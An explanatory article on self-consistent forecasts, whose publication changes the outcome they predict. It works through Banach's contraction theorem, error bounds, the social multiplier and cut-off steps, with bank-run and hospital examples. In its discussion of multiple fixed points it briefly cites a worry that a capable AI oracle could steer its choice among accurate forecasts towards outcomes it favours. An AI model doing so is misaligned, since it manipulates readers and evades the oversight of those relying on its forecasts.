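# When a predictor's influence is weak enough to leave only one self-consistent forecast

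## What is a self-consistent forecast, and what counts as influence?

A self-consistent forecast is one that remains accurate after people have read it and acted on it. Many forecasts have no effect on what they predict. As the sociologist Robert Merton pointed out in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. Forecasts about elections, prices, traffic or the health of a bank can change the outcome, because the people who read them help decide it.

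Suppose a bank's deposits have no government insurance, and a forecaster publishes an estimate that the bank has a 7% chance of failing within the year. Some depositors are worried by the forecast and withdraw their savings. The bank sells loans at a discount to pay them, which raises its chance of failing from 7% to 8.8%. If the forecaster had published 10% instead, more depositors would have withdrawn their savings, and the chance of failure would have risen to exactly 10%.

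Regulators worry about this in practice. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits at American banks and keeps a Problem Bank List, which had 66 banks on it at the end of 2024. It used to publish the combined assets of those banks as well as their number, but it dropped the assets figure in February 2025 because readers might misidentify the banks, according to the FDIC's *Fourth Quarter 2024* page. Travis Hill, then the acting chairman, also warned that a large jump in the total could start a bank run, as The Edge Malaysia reported in *US bank profits climb as regulator adjusts 'problem bank' tracking* (2025). Another way to deal with the problem, besides withholding a number, is to publish a self-consistent forecast, which takes a little notation to define exactly.

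### The response function

Let p be the published forecast, a probability between 0 and 1. The response function f(p) gives the probability that the event happens once the forecaster has published p and people have acted on it. For the bank above, f(p) = 0.06 + 0.4p, an invented rule chosen for easy sums. A published forecast of zero would give the bank a 6% chance of failing, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that chance by 0.4 percentage points.

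The baseline forecast is the probability of the event if nobody publishes a forecast, here 7%. It need not equal f(0), because a published forecast of zero reassures nervous depositors, whereas publishing nothing leaves their suspicions unchanged.

A forecast p is self-consistent when f(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point of f: put it in, and the same number comes out. For the bank the equation is 0.06 + 0.4p = p, so 0.06 = 0.6p and p = 0.10. The baseline fails the test, since f(0.07) = 0.088. (One bank either fails or survives, so nobody can check a probability against a single case. "Accurate" means that among many banks in the same position, with the same published figure of 10%, a tenth would fail.)

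If the outcome depends on what readers come to believe, the baseline stops describing the actual situation once people read it, even if a label says that it holds only for people who have not read it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, considers such a label for AI oracles, systems that only answer questions, and objects that its premise is false as soon as anyone reads the answer.

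On a graph with the published forecast p on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability f(p) on the vertical axis, the self-consistent forecasts are the points where the response curve, whatever its shape, meets the diagonal f(p) = p. The bank's response is a straight line that rises from 0.06 at p = 0 to 0.46 at p = 1 and crosses the diagonal at p = 0.10. To the left of the crossing, the line is above the diagonal, so the bank is more likely to fail than the forecast states. To the right, it is less likely to fail than the forecast states. The vertical gap between the line and the diagonal is the forecast's error. At a published forecast of 40%, the error is 18 points, because f(0.40) is only 0.22.

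Influence includes only the effects of publishing the forecast. Good forecasters give high numbers to banks that are about to fail, so forecasts and failures would be correlated even if no depositor ever read a forecast. That correlation is not part of f. Finding f means imagining the forecaster publishing different numbers about the same bank in the same condition. Heitzig notes that an oracle which models its own report should treat the report in this way, as an intervention and not as evidence. All effects of publication count towards f, whether they occur because depositors withdraw, a supervisor sends inspectors or another bank refuses a loan.

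The probability f(p) can be either the real chance of failure or the forecaster's own estimate of it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) use the forecaster's estimate in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, where a fixed point is a prediction that matches what the expert believes after making it. The two definitions agree if the forecaster understands how readers will respond. If the forecaster misjudges the readers, a forecast can be self-consistent by the forecaster's own estimate but wrong about the bank's real chance of failure.

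### Existence, number and choice

Three questions about self-consistent forecasts are easy to confuse: whether one exists, how many there are, and which one a predictor will give.

A single event always has at least one self-consistent forecast if f is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The curve runs from the left edge of the square to the right edge. If it starts in the bottom-left corner or ends in the top-right one, that corner is a self-consistent forecast. Otherwise it starts above the diagonal and ends below it, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere in between, and the forecast at that point is self-consistent. In their survey of the field, *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) credit this picture to the economist Herbert Simon.

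A self-consistent forecast may not exist if the probability of the outcome jumps as the forecast changes. Suppose a supervisor rescues a shaky bank whenever its published forecast of failure reaches 50%, and the rescue cuts the bank's chance of failing from 80% to 20%. Then no forecast is accurate, because any forecast below 50% leads to an 80% chance of failure and any other forecast leads to a 20% chance. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, deals with jumps by letting the forecaster randomise. In this example, a forecaster who tossed a coin between 49.9% and 50% for each such bank would see about half of them fail, against an average forecast of 49.95%. The average is almost right, though each forecast is still off by about 30 points.

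Continuity does not determine how many self-consistent forecasts there are. Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed, and whose investors will also read the answer. If the oracle says 0.1, money and effort stay away and her chance of success really is 0.1, whereas a forecast of 0.9 attracts both and is also accurate. A forecast of 0.8 would be accurate too, though only precariously. Heitzig concludes that the trouble with the self-consistency condition is "not existence but multiplicity". The question here is when a response function leaves exactly one self-consistent forecast and when it leaves several.

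When several forecasts are self-consistent, something other than accuracy has to determine which one the predictor gives, and Heitzig worries that a capable AI system could steer that choice towards outcomes it favours. When there is only one, the forecaster still has to find it. In the classic model that Palacio-Vera (2023) examines in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, this requires knowing the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera doubts that real forecasters would ever know so much.

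### Two ways to measure influence

"Weak influence" can mean a small range of influence or a low steepness. The range of influence is the gap between the highest and lowest outcome probabilities that any forecast could bring about. For the invented bank, these are 0.46 and 0.06, so the range is 0.40. The steepness is how much the outcome probability changes per unit change in the forecast, which for the same bank is 0.4 at every forecast. Steepness ignores the sign, so a response that falls by three points for each point the forecast rises has steepness 3. L is the largest steepness over all forecasts.

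When the curve is a straight line across the whole square, its range equals its steepness, L. The two can differ greatly for other curves. Suppose a second bank's depositors ignore any forecast up to 10%, and everyone who would leave has done so once the forecast reaches 12%. The curve is flat at 0.06, climbs to 0.46 between p = 0.10 and p = 0.12, and is flat again after that. The range is still 0.40, but the outcome rises by 0.40 while the forecast rises by only 0.02, so L is 20. The guarantee of a single self-consistent forecast depends on L, and holds whenever L is below 1, whatever the range.

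Historical data give some idea of the range for real banks. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used language models to search old newspapers and compile a record of 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. They estimate that a run raised a bank's probability of failing that year by 38 percentage points, when the average yearly failure rate was 0.89%. Whether a bank survived a run depended heavily on its health. Among the weakest tenth of banks, 59% of those that suffered a run failed, while runs on the strongest tenth seldom ended in failure.

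The closest match to a baseless alarming forecast is a set of 53 runs that newspapers attributed to misinformation or confusion. Only 11% of them (about six) ended in failure, and the banks that failed were weak or fraudulent. If a forecast can hurt a bank only by setting off a run, then the range of its influence can be no larger than the damage a run does. That limit looks low for a sound bank but could be more than half the scale for a very weak one. These records don't show how steep the influence is, because Correia and colleagues studied what runs did to banks and did not measure whether depositors respond differently to a published 8% than to a published 9%.

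### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating responses

A response is self-fulfilling where f rises with p, so that a higher forecast makes the event more likely, and self-defeating where f falls as p rises. The standard examples are bank runs for self-fulfilling responses and traffic for self-defeating ones. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes drivers leaving a concert who all take the side road that their navigation system predicts to be fastest, and so clog it. Palacio-Vera traces the contrast to two sorts of people. "Trackers", such as frightened depositors, do what they expect others to do, while "hermits", such as drivers avoiding a road they expect everyone else to take, do the opposite. The same response function can rise in some places and fall in others. For example, a modest warning of a bank run might frighten depositors,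 while a dire one might bring in a rescuer.

A self-fulfilling response moves the outcome towards the forecast, but the forecast can still be wrong. If the forecaster publishes 40% for the invented bank, the bank's chance of failing rises from 7% to 22%, which leaves the forecast 18 percentage points too high.

Merton, who coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy", used it more narrowly, for a belief that is false at the start and leads people to behave in ways that make it true. In his parable, the solvent and flourishing Last National Bank collapses in 1932 because depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent. Evidence from Correia and colleagues suggests that this outcome was unusual, since sound banks usually survived their runs. Merton named the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs 2009) narrows the term further by requiring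 that at least some of the people involved fail to see how their own belief produced the result. These restrictions don't affect the slope of f. Depositors who fully understand bank runs may still withdraw when the forecast goes up, because they expect the others to.

### From 1928 to performative prediction

Oskar Morgenstern, an economist who later helped found game theory, argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. Two papers gave a formal reply in 1954. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) studied prices, and a paper by Simon studied election forecasts, where voters may rally to the predicted winner or to the underdog. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which cannot alter events, from public ones, which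 can, and both papers showed that a correct public prediction exists as long as the response is continuous and the outcome bounded. For decades afterward, machine learning researchers still assumed that a model's predictions do not affect its data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which first appeared in 2020 and gave its name to a field, dropped that assumption. It applied the same self-consistency condition to trained models, and called a model stable if it is optimal for the data that its own use produces.

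### Several events, or a whole distribution

A forecaster often publishes many numbers at once. The forecast is then a list of probabilities, the response function turns one list into another, and the forecast is self-consistent if the response function leaves every entry unchanged. Sometimes the list can be split into separate problems. For example, if a lender scores a thousand applicants and each score affects only that applicant, perhaps by raising the interest rate and with it the risk of default, then each applicant has their own response function.

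Banks in one city are harder to treat separately. Correia and colleagues found that depositors were more likely to run on a bank after runs on others nearby. Suppose that each of two banks fails with probability 0.06, plus 0.3 times its own forecast, plus 0.1 times the other's. Publishing 10% for both is self-consistent, since 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.10. If the second bank's forecast is 30% instead, the first bank's chance of failing rises to 12%, so its 10% forecast is no longer accurate.

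The pencil argument doesn't work for lists, because there is no single curve to draw. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a more general result, replaces it and also requires continuity.

A forecast can also cover a quantity instead of an event, such as the share of deposits that customers will withdraw this month. The forecaster publishes a distribution, with a probability for each possible share, and the forecast is self-consistent if the share follows that distribution once customers have read it. This is a much stronger requirement than a correct average. Perdomo places the 1954 condition at the weak end of a scale, where predictions need only match outcomes overall. At the strong end, predictions must be right for each kind of individual and each forecast value. A self-consistent forecast is less certain to exist as the requirement gets stronger. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of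 economic events*, studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question for an economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data.

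## Why does weak influence leave exactly one accurate forecast?

Two different forecasts for the same bank can't both be accurate if each point added to the forecast raises the bank's chance of failing by at most 0.4 points, as it does for the invented bank. For forecasts of 10% and 60% to both be accurate, publishing 60% instead of 10% would have to raise that chance by 50 points, but it can raise it by at most 20. The same reasoning rules out any other pair.

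This argument is a special case of a theorem that the mathematician Stefan Banach published in 1922. Its proof solves an equation by repeatedly feeding each guess back into it. *The contraction principle in extended context* (Bessenyei, 2016) traces this technique to Cauchy, Liouville and Picard.

### Banach's theorem for forecasts

Let f be the response function for a single event, and suppose there is a number L below 1 such that, for every pair of forecasts p and q,

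|f(p) − f(q)| ≤ L |p − q|.

Then there is exactly one self-consistent forecast. Mathematicians call a function that meets this condition a contraction, because it shrinks the distance between any two forecasts by at least the factor L. Oesterheld and colleagues, who apply the theorem to forecasts, describe such a response as a world that dampens the prediction's influence.

The condition compares pairs of forecasts, but it is equivalent to a limit on the curve's steepness at each forecast. The outcome's total change between p and q is the sum of many small changes. If none of them exceeds L times the corresponding change in the forecast, the total can't exceed L times the distance between p and q. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines a contraction as a function whose steepest slope stays below one. Comparing pairs also works for curves with corners, where the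 slope changes abruptly.

There is at most one self-consistent forecast. If p and q are both self-consistent, then f(p) = p and f(q) = q, so the condition becomes |p − q| ≤ L |p − q|. Since L is less than 1, this holds only when |p − q| is zero, so p and q are the same forecast.

For a single event, the curve crossing the diagonal shows that there is at least one solution. Banach's proof also gives a way to find the solution, and it works for forecasts whose curves can't be drawn. The proof has three steps.

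Any starting forecast p₀ would produce an outcome probability p₁ = f(p₀), which can be used as the next forecast. That forecast would produce p₂ = f(p₁), and so on. Each revision is smaller than the one before, because |p₂ − p₁| = |f(p₁) − f(p₀)| ≤ L |p₁ − p₀|. After n revisions, the next is at most Lⁿ times the size of the first.

The revisions still to come after round n total at most (Lⁿ + Lⁿ⁺¹ + Lⁿ⁺² + …) |p₁ − p₀|, which equals Lⁿ/(1 − L) times the first revision. Trinity College Dublin's *The Contraction Mapping Theorem* derives this sum term by term. Since L is below 1, the total shrinks towards zero as n grows. The forecasts therefore get arbitrarily close to one another (a Cauchy sequence) and converge to some number p* between 0 and 1.

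Finally, p* is self-consistent. As pₙ approaches p*, f(pₙ) approaches f(p*), by the contraction condition. But f(pₙ) is the next forecast in the sequence, so it also approaches p*. A sequence cannot approach two different numbers, so f(p*) = p*.

### Revising a forecast by hand

Suppose a concert's chance of selling out is f(p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, where p is the published forecast. The chance rises with p because a confident forecast makes people hurry to buy tickets. If the forecaster starts from zero and keeps revising the forecast to match the chance it produces, the first revision gives 0.30, the second gives 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.42, and the next three give 0.468, 0.4872 and 0.49488. These forecasts approach 0.50, the only solution of p = 0.3 + 0.4p. The forecast's distance from 0.50 starts at 0.50 and shrinks to 0.20, 0.08, 0.032 and 0.0128, each 0.4 times the last. Starting from 1, the forecasts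 fall towards 0.50 through 0.70, 0.58 and 0.532.

With a self-defeating response, the revisions jump from one side of the answer to the other. If a road's chance of jamming is f(p) = 0.7 − 0.4p, the revisions starting from a forecast of zero are 0.70, 0.42, 0.532 and 0.4872. They also settle at 0.50, and the distance shrinks at the same rate, because the proof depends only on the size of the slope.

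A forecaster who knows f can do all this on paper and publish only the final number. One who doesn't know f could publish a forecast for many similar concerts, then publish the share that sold out as the next forecast. This takes longer, and works only if the public's response stays the same from one round to the next.

Under a contraction, repeated revision reaches the same forecast from any starting point. Otherwise, the starting point can matter a lot. In Heitzig's start-up example, the founder's baseline chance of success is 0.4, and repeated revision from there leads to the pessimistic forecast, never the optimistic ones. Oesterheld and colleagues note more generally that when there are several fixed points, accidents such as the starting forecast determine which one repeated revision reaches.

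### How far is a published forecast from the self-consistent one?

A forecaster can observe how far a published forecast q missed, meaning the gap between q and the outcome probability f(q) that it produced. What they would like to know is how far q is from p*. The contraction condition connects the two. The route from q to p* can go by way of f(q), so

|q − p*| ≤ |q − f(q)| + |f(q) − p*|.

Since p* = f(p*), the last term is |f(q) − f(p*)|, which is at most L |q − p*|. Moving it to the left-hand side and dividing by 1 − L gives the error bound:

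|q − p*| ≤ |f(q) − q| / (1 − L).

Suppose L is 0.2, and a forecaster who published 30% finds that the true chance was 28%. The self-consistent forecast, p*, is then within 0.02/0.8 = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points, of the published one. For a single event under a contraction, the true chance is below the forecast only when the forecast is above p*, so p* lies between 27.5% and 30%.

For a rising straight line, the bound is exact. The invented bank's baseline forecast of 7% led to an 8.8% chance of failure, a miss of 1.8 points, and 1.8/0.6 = 3 points is the distance from 7% to the self-consistent 10%. For a falling line, the bound overstates the distance, because the outcome lands on the opposite side of p* from the forecast. The true distance is then the miss divided by 1 + L.

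The bound partly answers Palacio-Vera's doubt that forecasters could know the whole response function. To apply it, they need only the error of one published forecast and an upper limit on the function's steepness. But that limit must come from another source, because results at a single forecast don't show how the outcome would have changed at another.

The miss is also hard to measure precisely. If a forecaster publishes 30% for 1,000 similar banks and 280 of them fail, the standard error on the 28% failure rate is about 1.4 points. Allowing for two standard errors, the true miss could be as large as 4.8 points, which would widen the bound from 2.5 points to 6.

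As L approaches 1, the bound becomes too loose to use. A 2-point miss puts the fixed point within 20 points of the forecast if L is 0.9, but within 200 points if L is 0.99, which rules nothing out because probabilities span only 100 points. When L is above 1, 1 − L is negative and the argument fails. Oesterheld and colleagues use the same step to limit how far a score-maximising forecaster's prediction can be from the fixed point, and they show that no simple limit of this kind holds once L reaches 1.

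When influence is just below the threshold, a forecast can be far from the self-consistent one and still look accurate. Take f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p, whose only self-consistent forecast is 0.50. If a forecaster publishes 0.40, the outcome probability is 0.41. The forecast is 10 points from the self-consistent one but misses by only one point, because the public's reaction moves the outcome toward the forecast. Distinguishing 41% from 40% at two standard errors would take nearly 10,000 cases, so an ordinary check of the forecaster's record would probably find nothing wrong.

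### The multiplier

The response curve itself shifts when circumstances change. Suppose bad news about property loans raises the bank's chance of failing by a small amount d at every possible forecast. The new response function is f(p) + d, and the self-consistent forecast moves from p* to p* + Δ, which has to satisfy

p* + Δ = f(p* + Δ) + d.

For a small move, f(p* + Δ) is approximately f(p*) + f′Δ, where f′ is the slope of the curve at p*. Since f(p*) = p*, this leaves Δ = f′Δ + d, and so

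Δ = d / (1 − f′).

The quantity 1/(1 − f′) is the multiplier. When f′ = 0.9, a 1-point shock moves the self-consistent forecast by 10 points. In the example above, raising the constant from 0.05 to 0.06 moves the solution from 0.50 to 0.60. The shock first raises the forecast by 1 point, which adds 0.9 points to the outcome. The forecast must then rise by another 0.9 points to match, which adds 0.81 points to the outcome, and so on. The sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … is 10. If a forecaster solves for the new forecast and publishes the full 10-point change at once, the outcome also moves by 10 points.

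For a response that is a rising straight line, the steepness is the same everywhere, and the costs of approaching the threshold look like this:

| Steepness | Limit on distance from p* after a 2-point miss | Move in p* after a 1-point shock | Revisions needed to cut a 50-point error below 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 points | 1.25 points | 3 |
| 0.4 | 3.3 points | 1.7 points | 5 |
| 0.9 | 20 points | 10 points | 38 |
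| 0.99 | 200 points | 100 points | 390 |

The 100 points in the bottom row can actually occur. With f(p) = 0.99p the only self-consistent forecast is 0, and with f(p) = 0.01 + 0.99p it is 1, so a shift of one point in the curve turns an impossible event into a certain one. Uniqueness holds in both cases. (The number of revisions grows in the same way for retrained models, as Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, point out.)

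This volatility arises only when the response is self-fulfilling. If f falls as p rises, f′ is negative and the multiplier is below 1. With a slope of −0.9, a 1-point shock moves the self-consistent forecast by only about half a point, but repeated revision converges as slowly as it does with a slope of +0.9.

The multiplier uses the slope at p* alone, while L is the largest slope anywhere. A curve can have a steepness of 0.95 near p = 0.8 and still have a multiplier close to 1 if its self-consistent forecast is on a flat stretch near 0.1. The approximation fails for large shocks, but the error bound still holds. After the shift, the old forecast p* misses by exactly d, so the new self-consistent forecast is at most |d|/(1 − L) from p*.

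### The social multiplier

Economists arrived at the same formula by studying how people copy one another. In *The Social Multiplier* (Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman, 2002), a person's behaviour depends on their own circumstances plus x times the average behaviour of their group. In a large group, any influence that acts on everyone then has 1/(1 − x) times the effect it has on one person alone. The group's average corresponds to the published forecast here, and x corresponds to f′.

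Glaeser and colleagues estimated the multiplier by comparing a characteristic's effect on groups with its effect on individuals. They used data from Dartmouth College, which assigns freshman roommates essentially at random, removing the worry that similar people choose to live together. Students who drank beer in high school were 10.4 percentage points more likely to join a fraternity or sorority. The corresponding effect was 14.5 points between dormitory floors, which held about eight students each, and 23.2 points between whole dormitories of about 28. Dividing these by the individual effect gives multipliers of 1.4 and 2.2. The evidence is thin because there were only 57 dormitories, and the standard error on the dormitory estimate, 19 points, was almost as large as the estimate. Glaeser and colleagues found no multiplier for freshman grades.

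Their figures for crime are larger. They compared actual crime rates with the rates predicted from the population's age structure and estimated multipliers of 1.7 across counties, 2.8 across states and 8.2 for the United States over time. By the formula, a multiplier of 8.2 means x = 0.88, which is close to the threshold. But Glaeser and colleagues thought the 8.2 was at least as likely to reflect unmeasured causes of crime that had changed along with the age structure.

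A large multiplier also makes it hard to establish from historical records whether there is only one solution. Glaeser and Scheinkman (2001), in *Non-Market Interactions*, prove that equilibrium is unique when everyone's response to their peers has a slope between −1 and 1, whoever those peers are. They also observe that as the slope approaches 1, two populations in slightly different circumstances can behave very differently, and that someone who cannot see those circumstances may be unable to distinguish this from a case with several equilibria. The same applies to forecasts. If two apparently similar banks have accurate forecasts of 10% and 40%, the gap might come from a small hidden difference between the banks, amplified because depositors respond to the forecast with a slope of 0.95, or either forecast might have been accurate for either bank.

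### Forecasts of whole distributions

When a forecast covers more than two outcomes, the theorem needs a measure of the distance between two distributions. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. For a finite list of outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences. For example, if one forecaster gives a bank a 70% chance of surviving alone, 20% of merging and 10% of failing, and another gives 60%, 25% and 15%, the differences are 10, 5 and 5 points, so the distance is 10 points. The two forecasts differ by at most 10 points on any event, such as "the bank merges or fails".

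Write P and Q for two forecast distributions and TV for the distance between them. If

TV(f(P), f(Q)) ≤ L · TV(P, Q)

for all P and Q, with L below 1, there is exactly one self-consistent distribution. The proof is the same as before, line by line, with TV in place of the absolute difference. The error bound carries over too.

Let m be the forecast probability that the bank merges and x the forecast probability that it fails. Suppose the actual probability of failure is 0.07 + 0.3x, since a higher forecast of failure frightens depositors, and the actual probability of a merger is 0.16 + 0.1m + 0.2x, since a higher forecast of either outcome attracts bidders. Otherwise the bank survives alone. The failure equation gives x = 0.07/0.7 = 0.10. The merger equation then becomes m = 0.18 + 0.1m, so m = 0.20. The self-consistent forecast is 70% survival, 20% merger and 10% failure.

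To find L for a straight-line response like this one, it is enough to compare the forecasts that treat one outcome as certain. A forecast of certain survival leads to probabilities of 77%, 16% and 7%, and a forecast of certain failure leads to 27%, 36% and 37%. The forecasts are 100 points apart and the results are 50 points apart, a ratio of 0.5. The other pairs give smaller ratios, 0.4 and 0.1, so L is 0.5. When the forecast is revised repeatedly, starting from certain survival, its distance to the answer falls from 30 points to 7, then 1.9, then about 0.6, more than halving each time.

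Whether the condition holds can depend on how distance is measured. Suppose three banks each fail with probability 0.02 + 0.5p, where p is the published forecast for the largest bank. Raising p by 1 point raises each bank's chance of failing by half a point. If the distance between two lists of forecasts is the largest gap for any one bank, the outcomes move at most half as far as the forecasts, and the condition holds. If the distance is the sum of the gaps, a 1-point change in the forecasts can produce a 1.5-point change in the outcomes, and the condition fails. Either way, the only self-consistent list gives every bank a 4% chance of failing.

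It is enough for the response to be a contraction in one suitable distance. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) allows this choice of distance in its definition of a contraction, and adds that for straight-line responses even the best-known conditions of this type are stricter than uniqueness requires. The constants also depend on the distance, so a value of L measured in one distance cannot be used in an error bound stated in another. Oesterheld and colleagues, for instance, use Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences.

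Total variation distance is a poor way to measure influence when the forecast is of a quantity. Suppose a bank's customers will withdraw exactly 3% of deposits plus 0.4 times whatever share the forecaster announces. An announcement of 5% is self-consistent, and an announcement of 10% leads to withdrawals of 7%. The influence is weak, but a distribution with all its probability on 5% and one with all its probability on 7% have no outcome in common, so their total variation distance is 1, the largest possible. The forecasts of 5% and 10% are also a distance of 1 apart, so by this measure the outcomes are no closer together than the forecasts. The earth mover's distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, falls from 5 points between the forecasts to 2 between the outcomes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues chose that distance for performative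 prediction.

### Which assumptions do the work?

The proof that repeated revisions converge requires the set of permitted forecasts to be complete, meaning that every sequence whose later forecasts all get arbitrarily close to one another has its limit in the set. The numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive are complete, and so are the distributions over any set of outcomes under total variation distance. If a forecaster's rules forbid a forecast of exactly zero and the response is f(p) = 0.5p, each revision halves the forecast, which approaches zero but can never equal it. Rounding causes a milder version of the problem. If the invented bank's constant were 0.065 instead of 0.06, the self-consistent forecast would be 10.83%, and no whole percentage would be exactly right. The nearest, 11%, leads to a 10.9% chance of failure, which is close enough for any practical purpose.

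The other assumption is that a single L below 1 works for every pair of forecasts, which is stronger than requiring each distance to shrink by some amount. The proof of uniqueness needs only the weaker condition, because revision leaves two self-consistent forecasts unchanged and so can't bring them closer together. The proof of existence needs the single L because it adds up the sizes of the revisions, and if these shrink by a smaller proportion each time, their total can be infinite.

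When the quantity being forecast is unbounded, weak influence can leave no accurate forecast. Suppose that announcing a price of x dollars, for any x of at least 1, makes the actual price x + 1/x. Any two announced prices lead to actual prices that are closer together, but the actual price is always above the announced one, so no forecast is accurate. If the forecaster starts at $1 and keeps revising the forecast to match the resulting price, the forecasts go to $2, $2.50 and $2.90, and keep rising without limit.

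Because probabilities are limited to the range from 0 to 1, strict shrinkage is enough to guarantee exactly one self-consistent forecast. Some forecast in that range must have the smallest miss, meaning the smallest gap between the forecast and the outcome probability it produces. If that miss were not zero, publishing the resulting outcome probability as the next forecast would give a smaller miss, which is a contradiction.

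*Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026) proves that there is still only one accurate forecast for an S-shaped, or logistic, response whose slope reaches exactly 1 at one point and is lower everywhere else. Banach's theorem no longer applies in this case, so the paper proves separately that revisions converge, and there is no longer any guarantee about speed or error. For example, f(p) = 1/(1 + e^(−4(p − 0.5))) crosses the diagonal only at p = 0.5, where its slope is 1. A forecaster who starts from 0.9 is still about 6 points from the answer after 100 revisions and about 2 points away after 1,000. With a straight line of steepness 0.4, three revisions would bring the forecast within 3 points.

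Publishing 60% for this event leads to an outcome probability of 59.87%, so a forecast 10 points above the self-consistent 50% misses by only about an eighth of a point. The multiplier formula would divide by zero here, but the actual effect of a shock is large and finite. If the whole curve rises by a tenth of a point, the self-consistent forecast moves from 50% to about 59%. If the curve rises by one point, the forecast moves to about 70%.

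## Does the size of the influence matter, or its steepness?

A forecast that barely moves the outcome can still leave the forecaster with two accurate numbers to choose from. Suppose a hospital gives a demanding treatment only to patients whose published chance of survival is at least 50%. For one patient, the treatment would raise that chance from 48% to 52%, so the response function is

f(p) = 0.48 if p < 0.5, and f(p) = 0.52 if p ≥ 0.5.

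If the forecaster publishes 48%, the patient goes without the treatment and has a 48% chance of surviving. If the forecaster publishes 52%, the patient gets the treatment and has a 52% chance. Both forecasts are self-consistent, although no forecast can move the patient's chance by more than 4 points.

The influence here has a small range but is very steep. Forecasts of 49.9% and 50% are 0.1 points apart and lead to outcomes 4 points apart, a ratio of 40. Pairs closer to the cut-off give larger ratios, without limit, so no L satisfies the contraction condition.

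There can be more than one accurate forecast even without a jump. If the patient's chance of getting the treatment rose smoothly from zero at a forecast of 49% to certainty at 51%, the steepness would be 2. Forecasts of 48% and 52% would still be accurate, and so would 50%. If the same rise ran from 45% to 55%, the steepness would be 0.4 and only 50% would be accurate. Between two accurate forecasts, the outcome has to rise by exactly as much as the forecast does, so with a 4-point influence they can be at most 4 points apart.

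The position of the cut-off matters too. If the hospital treated only patients with a forecast of at least 60%, a forecast of 52% would no longer lead to treatment, and 48% would be the only accurate forecast.

| Response | Range | Steepness | Self-consistent forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 + 0.04p | 4 points | 0.04 | 50% |
| Step from 48% to 52% at p = 0.5 | 4 points | no limit | 48%, 52% |
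| 0.05 + 0.9p | 90 points | 0.9 | 50% |
| Step from 5% to 95% at p = 0.5 | 90 points | no limit | 5%, 95% |

### Why cut-offs produce steps

Many decisions based on forecasts are all-or-nothing. A lender might refuse to renew a firm's credit if the firm's published risk of default is above 10%. If the firm has a 9% risk of default with the credit and a 12% risk without it, a published forecast of either 9% or 12% would be accurate.

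A person's response can jump even without a written rule. Cachon and Netessine (2012), in *Game Theory in Supply Chain Analysis*, describe a player with two good options, whose best choice jumps from one to the other after a small change in what a rival does. Similarly, a small change in a forecast could switch a depositor from leaving all their savings in a bank to withdrawing everything.

The outcome's probability can also step down as the forecast rises. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reports that public schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off. It cites evidence from Wisconsin that students just below the cut-off are more likely to graduate than those just above it. A downward step can't leave two accurate forecasts, but it can leave none, as with the supervisor who rescues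 any bank with a forecast of 50% or more.

When many people act on a forecast, the outcome changes more gradually with the forecast if they have different cut-offs for acting. Suppose the outcome would rise by 4 points if every reader acted, and the readers' cut-offs are evenly spread between 45% and 55%. Within that range, each extra point in the forecast leads another tenth of the readers to act and raises the outcome by 0.4 points. The steepness is the total effect multiplied by the share of readers whose cut-offs lie within each unit of the forecast. If the readers were lenders and a regulator gave them all the same limit, the total effect would still be 4 points, but the outcome would rise much more steeply at that limit.

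### What a small range guarantees

A small range does keep all the self-consistent forecasts close together. If p is self-consistent, then p = f(p), so p lies between the lowest and highest outcome probabilities that any forecast could produce. Two self-consistent forecasts therefore can't be further apart than those two probabilities are. This holds even if f jumps. For a list of events, it holds for each entry separately.

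The limit can't be tightened in general. For example, the bank whose depositors react only to forecasts between 10% and 12% has accurate forecasts of 6%, about 10.2% and 46%, which span its whole range.

A small range also limits the damage from publishing the wrong number. For the hospital patient, any forecast between 48% and 52% is within 4 points of the outcome it produces. But small differences add up over many cases. If the hospital has 1,000 such patients, about 480 will survive if the forecaster publishes 48% for all of them, and about 520 will if the forecaster publishes 52%. Both forecasts would be equally accurate, so nobody could tell from the forecaster's record that about 40 more patients had died because of the lower one.

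### When a steep response still leaves one forecast

A steepness below 1 is sufficient for a single self-consistent forecast, but it isn't necessary. For one event, it is enough that f is continuous and never rises as fast as the diagonal. In symbols, for every pair of forecasts with p < q,

f(q) − f(p) < q − p.

Two self-consistent forecasts would make the two sides equal, so there can't be more than one, and continuity guarantees at least one.

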